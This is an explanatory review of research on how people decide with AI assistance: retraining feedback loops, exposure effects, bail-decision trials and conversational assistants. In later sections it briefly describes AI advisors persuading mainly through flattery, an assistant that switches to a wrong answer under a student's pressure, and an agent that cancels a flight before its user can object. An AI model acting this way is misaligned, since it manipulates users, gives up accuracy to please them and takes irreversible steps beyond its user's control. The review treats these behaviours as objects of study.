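Suppose two hospitals introduce the same classifier, which is correct for 80% of patients. If m is the classifier's accuracy in per cent, doctors who use it in Hospital A are right 45 + 0.5m per cent of the time. In Hospital B, where doctors often override good suggestions and accept bad ones, they are right 30 + 0.5m per cent of the time.

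| Version | Hospital A: model | Hospital A: doctors with model | Hospital B: model | Hospital B: doctors with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | 85% | 87.5% | 70% | 65% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 88.8% | 65% | 62.5% |
| Stable point | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

The company can't use its usual tests to tell these hospitals apart, because each new version of the model scores 100% against the doctors' latest decisions in both places. It would have to compare the models' outputs with the true diagnoses to see that one model is improving and the other is getting worse.

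There can also be several stable points for the same group of doctors, so the quality of the first model can have a lasting effect. For example, if F crosses the line F(m) = m at 60%, 75% and 90%, a first model with 70% accuracy could lead down to 60%, while one with 80% could lead up to 90%.

### The knapsack study

Sühr and colleagues estimated part of F in an experiment on the knapsack problem. Participants chose from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to pack the most valuable selection without exceeding a weight limit. People find the best selection hard to spot, but a computer can calculate it, so the researchers could compare every decision with it.

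The study had 1,408 participants, who each solved ten problems with three minutes per problem. The researchers excluded 119 who had reloaded the page or used the browser's back button. The score was the value of the packed items as a percentage of the maximum.

The researchers first tested whether money improved performance when people had no AI. Participants earned a bonus of 0, 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point by which their average score exceeded 70%. Scores were between 88.6% and 90% in all four groups, with no significant differences. A second 10-pence group, who took a quiz to check that they understood the bonus, did no better than the first.

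Other participants saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from about 72% to 92%. People who used the weakest model scored 89.4%, far above the model itself and not significantly below the 90.9% scored by people without AI. People who used the strongest model scored 92.6%, about half a point above the model. That gain was not significant either, so the researchers treated 92% as an estimated stable point. If the model started at 72%, one perfect round of retraining would raise it to 89.4%, and later rounds would bring it close to 92%.

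This equilibrium is only about one point better than people achieved alone. People sometimes submitted a packing worth less than the AI's, even though the screen displayed the value of both. Always submitting the better of the two would have raised F and its equilibrium.

The estimate also rests on several assumptions:

- **Perfect learning.** Each new model matches the quality of the decisions it learns from. Imperfect learning could slow the process or change where it ends.
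- **No actual retraining.** The researchers trained all six models on optimal solutions, not on participants' decisions. A model trained on people's answers might make different mistakes and prompt a different response, even at the same average quality.
- **Straight lines between six points.** The study did not test models below 72% or above 92%.
- **A fixed response.** People react to the tenth version as they did to the first, with no change in skill or trust.

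A gain too small to distinguish from zero is also weak evidence that improvement has stopped. When Sühr and colleagues instead counted how often people found the best possible packing, they found no stable point in the range they tested.

The experiment found an upward path on a task where people can easily check a suggestion by adding up the values. A doctor has no such total to check a suggestion against. The study did not test the downward path, which remains a theoretical possibility.

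The assumption that people respond to the AI in a fixed way matters most if using the AI also changes their skill. Suppose doctors at Hospital A lose some ability, and their accuracy with the classifier falls from 45 + 0.5m to 40 + 0.5m, where m is the classifier's accuracy in percent. Their accuracy immediately drops by five points, but the stable point falls by ten, from 90% to 80%, because each new model learns from the weaker decisions and then gives worse advice.

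### Effects that depend on a history of exposure

If past AI use changes people, the effect of AI help depends on what a person has experienced up to that point. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects by comparing people with different histories. Suppose four groups of doctors have the following accuracy in the sixth month of a trial.

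| History | Accuracy in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 80% |
| Has the AI for the first time this month | 86% |
| Has had the AI every month | 84% |
| Had the AI for five months, but not this month | 76% |

The four effects are:

- **Immediate effect.** First-time use compared with no use: 86 − 80 = +6 points.
- **Habituation effect.** Continuous use compared with first-time use: 84 − 86 = −2 points.
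- **Global effect.** Continuous use compared with no use: 84 − 80 = +4 points. This is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- **Skilling effect.** Working without the AI after using it, compared with never having had it: 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A trial that compared only doctors who always had the AI with doctors who never did would show a gain of four points, but not the shrinking benefit or the loss of unaided skill. The effects don't show why behaviour changed. The benefit could shrink because doctors had begun to accept everything the AI suggested or because they had begun to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which.

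Testing people without the AI before and after a trial is useful, but it doesn't show how the AI affected their learning. Suppose all these doctors scored 75% at the start. Those who lost access to the AI in month six would seem to have gained a point, although colleagues who never had it gained five. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, also notes that removing the AI shows what a person can do now, but not what they would have learned without it. Measuring that requires a control group with no AI during the same period.

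People's advantage from using AI can grow even while their performance falls both with and without it. In Heydari's example, performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while the same people's unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, so the AI's apparent contribution rises from 10 points to 15. Researchers therefore need to report both scores as well as the difference between them.

### Trials that can separate the effects

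Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomly assigns people to different schedules of AI access. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some start without it and gain it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. Each period after the first therefore includes people with all four histories in the table. A trial with five periods needs at least ten people to fill every schedule, and many more for precise estimates.

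A common alternative is to decide at random, case by case, whether the person sees the AI's suggestion. This works if each decision is independent of earlier ones. Otherwise, the unassisted decisions come from people the AI has already influenced, and the assisted ones come from people who have used the AI less than they would in normal use.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and seeing its advice on every case makes doctors 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether the advice is right or wrong. This habit raises their accuracy by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 points. In a trial that shows the advice in a random half of cases, the habit becomes only half as strong and adds six points, so the trial underestimates the long-run benefit by six points, however many cases it includes. If doctors instead grew tired of an AI that is usually right and followed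 it less, the trial would overestimate the benefit.

The new design needs many decision-makers to improve on case-by-case assignment. In simulations of growing reliance, its estimate of the average global effect had a smaller overall error only with at least about 175 decision-makers when the carry-over from past use was strong, and at least about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's literature review had 89. A small trial might do better to assign each person to have the AI throughout or not at all, which gives an unbiased estimate of the global effect but can't separate the other effects.

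In a review of 274 randomised trials of AI-assisted decisions from 2023 to mid-2026, only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect of AI assistance changed with repeated exposure or persisted after the AI was gone. The median participant made 28 decisions. An AI tool searched for and screened the trials and extracted their details, which one of the researchers checked, so the count may be slightly off.

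A longer trial needs several sessions, with some cases that participants must solve alone. Huang and Vishnoi suggest assigning these unassisted cases at random and recording how much people delegate in the other cases. Such data could test their model's prediction that people who start with similar skill can diverge in skill if some delegate a little more than others. Another unassisted test weeks later would show whether a loss like the one Liu and colleagues found persists.

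The design by Wang and Baiocchi assumes that the AI stays the same and that participants don't influence one another. Doctors on the same ward talk about the software, so a hospital trial may have to assign whole wards or sites to each schedule. If the developer retrains the AI during the trial, researchers also need cases whose answers come from outside the loop, such as diagnoses that independent specialists have confirmed. Testing each new version and the unassisted doctors on those cases would show whether a change in the team's score came from the people, the AI or both.

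## What the loop leaves out of real decisions

When a judge holds a defendant in jail, nobody can check what the defendant would have done if released, whereas independent specialists can check a diagnosis. The judge's decision therefore determines which outcomes researchers see. The four-step loop can't represent this, because it gives every case a correct answer y regardless of what the person decides. It also assumes that the options and their values are fixed before the case arrives, and that the suggestion is complete before the person decides. Adding a changing quantity such as trust or skill doesn't remove any of these assumptions.

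### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and requires bail from the other 300. Police later rearrest 140 of the 700. The judge made at least 140 mistakes, but some of the 300 would also have avoided arrest if released, and nobody knows how many. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Comparing judges by the rearrest rates of the defendants they release doesn't solve it, because a judge who releases only the safest people will have a low rate and may still require bail from many others unnecessarily.

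Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed that a randomised trial can reveal whether a recommendation improves decisions. Their data came from 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. For each defendant, a judge chose between cash bail, which requires a deposit for release from jail, and a signature bond, which requires none. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history, recommended one or the other. The researchers calculated the recommendation for every case, but in each case the judge had only a 50% chance of seeing it.

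The study replaces y with two potential outcomes, y(0) for what the defendant would do after a signature bond and y(1) for what they would do after cash bail. The researchers count a decision as correct if it matches y(0), meaning a signature bond for someone who would stay out of trouble on one and cash bail for someone who would not. The table gives invented results for two groups of 1,000 defendants and uses "released" to mean given a signature bond.

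| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, not rearrested | 560 | 590 |
| Released, rearrested | 140 | 160 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 250 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would avoid rearrest if released. Random assignment makes N the same in both groups, on average. The judge unnecessarily required cash bail from N − 560 people without the score and N − 590 with it. Nobody knows N, but it cancels out when we subtract, so the score prevented 30 unnecessary bail decisions. It also led to 20 more releases that ended in rearrest, so the total number of mistakes fell by 10.

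If an unnecessary bail decision counts ℓ times as much as a release that ends in rearrest, the change in total harm is 20 − 30ℓ. The score therefore reduces harm by 10 when ℓ = 1 but increases it by 5 when ℓ = 0.5. Researchers can measure this change from the trial even though they can't count the judge's mistakes in either group.

The method assumes that the researchers assign the score at random, that defendants do not know whether the judge saw it, and that seeing the score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. The second assumption means that the score can affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. The third is the most doubtful, because a judge may apply what they learn from the score to cases without it. Wang and Baiocchi identified this weakness in trials that randomise case by case. An earlier analysis of the same trial the method was applied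 to found evidence consistent with no such carry-over.

The score had little effect in Dane County. The judge's decisions matched its recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge didn't see the score and 75.5% when the judge did. Seeing the score did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

### Judging a score that never decided alone

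Researchers also want to know whether decisions based on the score alone would be better than the judge's, but no case in the trial was decided that way. Where the judge and the score agree, their results are the same. In the group without the score, the judge released defendants despite a cash-bail recommendation in 20.7% of cases, and the outcomes show whether the judge or the score was right. In another 9.4%, the judge required cash bail although the score recommended release, and the data can't show which was right about each defendant.

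Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the score could have had. Across that range, the score would have required cash bail unnecessarily from more people than the judge did. For new violent crime, it would also have made more mistakes overall. This is partly because only 5% of the defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so most cash-bail recommendations count as mistakes by this measure.

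For violent crime, the judge did better than the score if an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 0.35 times as much as a release followed by a violent crime. For missed court dates, the weight had to be at least 1.63. Below these weights, the researchers could not tell from the data which was better. They gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model, which likewise recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge imposed it.

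These results cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. They support the claim that such comparisons are possible more strongly than the claim that risk scores don't help judges.

### When the verdict depends on values

The Dane County analysis counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be rearrested after release, even if bail would not have prevented the crime. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses both potential outcomes to separate defendants into four groups.

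| Group | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested after cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

Cash bail does good only in the "preventable" group. But nobody sees both outcomes for the same person, so researchers can't tell which group a defendant belongs to.

The researchers can still estimate the average value of a set of decisions if they accept two more assumptions. The value of each decision must be the sum of two parts, one for what happened and one for what would have happened under the other decision. The researchers' data must also include everything relevant to the outcome that the judge knew. Randomising the score does not guarantee this, because the judge still chooses who gets cash bail.

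Imai and colleagues applied the method to 9,855 cases from a trial in four Utah counties. The second assumption is more believable there than usual because the judges decided from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files, including the police officer's written account of the arrest. The researchers used a language model to convert these accounts into data they could adjust for. The assumption could still fail if the conversion missed something the judges had noticed.

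The PSA was harsher than the judge in Dane County but more lenient than the judges in Utah. When it recommended release, Utah judges required cash bail about 80% of the time if they had not seen the recommendation and about 72% of the time if they had.

Imai and colleagues judged these decisions under several sets of values. They varied how heavily they counted cash bail itself, a crime committed after bail, and regret over decisions that turned out to be unnecessary. The more heavily they counted cash bail against a decision, the more often the decisions made with the score were judged better. For some sets of values, the data were not enough to determine which decisions were better.

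Whether the score helped depends partly on how bad it is to require bail from someone who didn't need it, and a court or legislature has to make that judgment. The Utah study counted rearrests over two years, so the outcomes also arrive too late for a judge to learn from them between cases.

### Problems that nobody has settled

The Utah analysis leaves the values open, but it still requires a known list of options and outcomes. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions lack such a list. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly says that the left path is shorter and so recommends it. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

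By the usual count, the hiker correctly accepted a right suggestion. But it might have been better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or call someone with more experience, and the tool's recommendation covered none of these.

Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, the decision-maker knows all the options and possible consequences, and can in principle learn their probabilities. In a large world, some of these are unknowable. Leonard Savage, whose axioms support much of modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds.

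They distinguish three levels at which a person might need help:

- **Choice.** Which of the available options is best?
- **Strategy.** How should the person choose, for example by following a rule, taking small steps or delegating to an AI?
- **Structure.** Which goals and options should the person consider in the first place?

Research on trust calibration aims to match people's trust in an AI to how trustworthy it is, and mostly concerns whether to accept a particular answer. Benk and Sokol argue that this requires a fixed standard and a way to tell whether the AI is correct. Neither is guaranteed in a large world, where talking to the AI may even change what the person wants. They acknowledge that Guo and colleagues' rational benchmark works well, but only because it assumes the problem is already settled.

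Hullman and colleagues had already replied in their work on decision problems. Researchers may study unsettled problems, but such studies are descriptive and can't conclude that people decided badly. A descriptive study can also prepare for an evaluation. Researchers could first find out what people in a field value, then turn those values into a scoring rule and explain it to participants in a second experiment. Anyone who rejects Bayesian decision theory as the standard should defend an alternative just as rigorously.

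In an imagined study of election forecasts, participants see a forecast and choose whether to vote, and they earn 25 cents if their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting costs nothing and has no effect on the result, but the instructions don't make this clear. The researchers might hope that this vagueness lets participants behave like real voters, who may vote to feel like good citizens. But participants might just be guessing at the rules, so the researchers can't conclude that one way of displaying the forecast leads to better decisions.

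The researchers could define the problem properly by charging for each vote and explaining that votes don't affect the result. A rational participant would then never vote, and the experiment would reveal little about elections. Hullman and colleagues conclude that a well-defined problem is necessary for judging decisions but doesn't guarantee a meaningful study.

Both sides agree that the benchmark applies only to a defined problem. Hullman and colleagues establish a limit on what researchers can infer. Benk and Sokol don't refute that limit. They object that the standard excludes the most interesting settings, but it only stops researchers from claiming that people in those settings decided badly.

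Benk and Sokol are right that a person can score well on a problem that someone else defined badly, and their voting example supports this. But they present no data and no way to score how well a person has structured a problem, and they admit that judging decisions by their process is difficult. Their hiking example would fit the standard framework if a designer added "wait" to the options and counted injuries in the score. Their objection is stronger when nobody could have listed the options beforehand, or when the advice changes the person's goals.

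When a decision has no correct answer, such as how much to give to charity, researchers can't classify anyone as over-relying on advice, but they can still measure its influence by comparing the decisions of people who did and didn't receive it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people. Those making decisions entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money.

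In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 520 people discussed personal, subjective questions with a language model. Those who used it as an "oracle" in at least one message changed their decisions more than the others did, with an average shift of 1.16 compared with 0.89. Less certain people may have been more likely both to use the model this way and to change their minds, so the difference doesn't show that the oracle users relied on it too much.

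### Conversations about a fixed suggestion

A conversation can explain a suggestion or help create it, and the loop handles the first case fairly well. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of that case in which 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants read 11 facts about each applicant and received an AI's prediction in an answer-first design.

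Some participants could explore explanations of the prediction on a dashboard. Others got the same kinds of explanation in a chat window by choosing questions, such as which facts mattered most or what smallest change would reverse the prediction. In another version, a language model ran the chat, and people could type questions in their own words.

People who used the chat understood the AI somewhat better than those with the dashboard and trusted it more. But both groups clearly over-relied on its predictions, and the language model made this worse. He et al. suggest that interactive explanations create an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand the system better than they do. The experiment supports the finding of over-reliance more directly than this explanation. The language model also changed two things at once, since it allowed free-form questions and gave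 more fluent answers.

The prediction stayed the same however long people chatted about it. Each case therefore had one first answer, one AI answer and one final decision, so the usual measures still worked.

### The defence of one-shot experiments

Many experiments deliberately exclude conversation. In their study of beliefs about an AI used for three tasks, Biswas and colleagues had people either use the AI's answer or act alone. They argue that this isolates how beliefs and self-confidence affect reliance, because editing and negotiation can't interfere. They call this choice delegation and distinguish it from consultation, where people ask for ideas but keep control of the result. They also point out that programmers make much the same choice when they accept or ignore code suggestions, as do users of writing tools such as Grammarly.

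Jones and colleagues provide some evidence on whether such results carry over to conversations. In one of their experiments, students either discussed a question with the AI assistant or saw only a fixed message with its recommended answer. The conversations were much more persuasive than the messages, but a record of good advice did not increase persuasiveness significantly more for conversations than for messages. A one-shot experiment may therefore show how people respond to an advisor's track record but underestimate how often they will follow a conversational assistant.

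A fixed message also leaves out how a conversation persuades. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success in these conversations. In another experiment, students followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65%, and past good advice helped the AI advisors more than the human ones.

Biswas and colleagues see one-shot experiments as a foundation for studying richer interactions. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works and records who adapts to whom.

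| Who adapts | Works |
|---|---|
| Nobody (single-shot design) | 23 |
| The person adapts to the AI | 12 |
| The AI adapts to the person | 8 |
| Both adapt | 7 |

Only 11 of the works Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed followed people for more than one episode, so most could not have detected a gradual change in skill or trust. The figures don't estimate the share of single-shot designs in the whole field, because Moghaddam and Alipour searched for a wide range of mechanisms instead of trying to find every study, and they included benchmarks and theoretical papers. Still, 23 single-shot designs is a large number given that they were looking for adaptive collaboration.

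They propose tests in which the same partners work together repeatedly. Researchers would compare the team with its better member in each episode and track whether reliance becomes more appropriate over time. These tests would complement one-shot experiments, which remain the easier way to find out why a particular change occurs.

### A conversation in loop notation

The discussions that Jones and colleagues studied show what the loop needs in order to describe a conversation. Each round has four parts:

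- **Input.** The student sees a question x with two possible answers, and gives a first answer y^H and a confidence rating.
- **Exchange.** In turn k, the student sends a message mₖ and the assistant replies with hₖ = h(x, a, Cₖ₋₁, mₖ). Here a is the answer that the researchers told the assistant to defend, and Cₖ₋₁ is the conversation so far. The student can continue or stop, up to a limit of five minutes.
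- **Decision.** After K turns, the student gives a final answer u.
- **Reward.** In the versions with feedback, the student learns the correct answer y.

The original loop has no messages from the person, no conversation history and no choice of when to stop. Its suggestion h(x) depends only on the case, but each reply here also depends on what the student has written.

The experiment remains easy to score because the assigned answer, a, never changes. Researchers can treat it as the AI's answer, y^AI, and count how often students switched to it. An ordinary assistant has no assigned answer and may change what it says. Suppose a student first answers B, which is wrong, and the assistant says the answer is A. The student objects, the assistant switches to B, and the student's final answer is B.

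| Reply treated as the AI's suggestion | How the round counts |
|---|---|
| First reply (A, right) | The student rejected a right suggestion: under-reliance |
| Last reply (B, wrong) | The student followed a wrong suggestion: over-reliance |

If only initial disagreements count, using the last reply as y^AI would remove the round from the data, because that reply matches the student's first answer. The switch rate, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and weight of advice all require a single y^AI, and neither reply is the obvious choice, so none of these measures has a clear value here. Reliance loss and discrimination loss have the same problem, since they assume a choice between two fixed answers.

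The error boundary also changes, from f(x, h(x)) to f(x, C_K), because whether the AI is correct now depends on the conversation as well as the question. A student's mental model may include beliefs about conversations rather than types of question, such as the belief that the assistant gives in under pressure.

If the question has a correct answer, researchers can still score u and compare the team with unaided people and with the AI alone. They can also randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant. *Is That Clear?* (2026) randomly assigned people making everyday decisions to an assistant that asked clarifying questions before answering or to one that answered immediately. The researchers built the answers from paragraphs that language models had written in advance, and made some answers break one of the user's requirements. This let them study how people reacted to a known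 error within a conversation.

Other researchers record what people do during the exchange. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) logged the mouse movements of 77 people and noted when they left the chat window, which may mean they were using another tool. Such logs can show that someone checked an answer, but researchers also need to know which answers were wrong to tell whether the person checked the right ones.

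The loop needs a further change to describe a person supervising an AI agent that acts by itself, because the agent's actions can alter the case. The input becomes xₖ₊₁, which depends on xₖ and on what the agent has just done, and the single decision u becomes a series of decisions to allow, correct or redirect the agent. If an agent cancels a flight before the traveller objects, stopping it won't bring back the seat. An experimenter can't tell from a single final score which of the traveller's decisions was the mistake. To find out, the experimenter could save the state of a simulated task just before a correction, then run the agent from that point with and without the correction.
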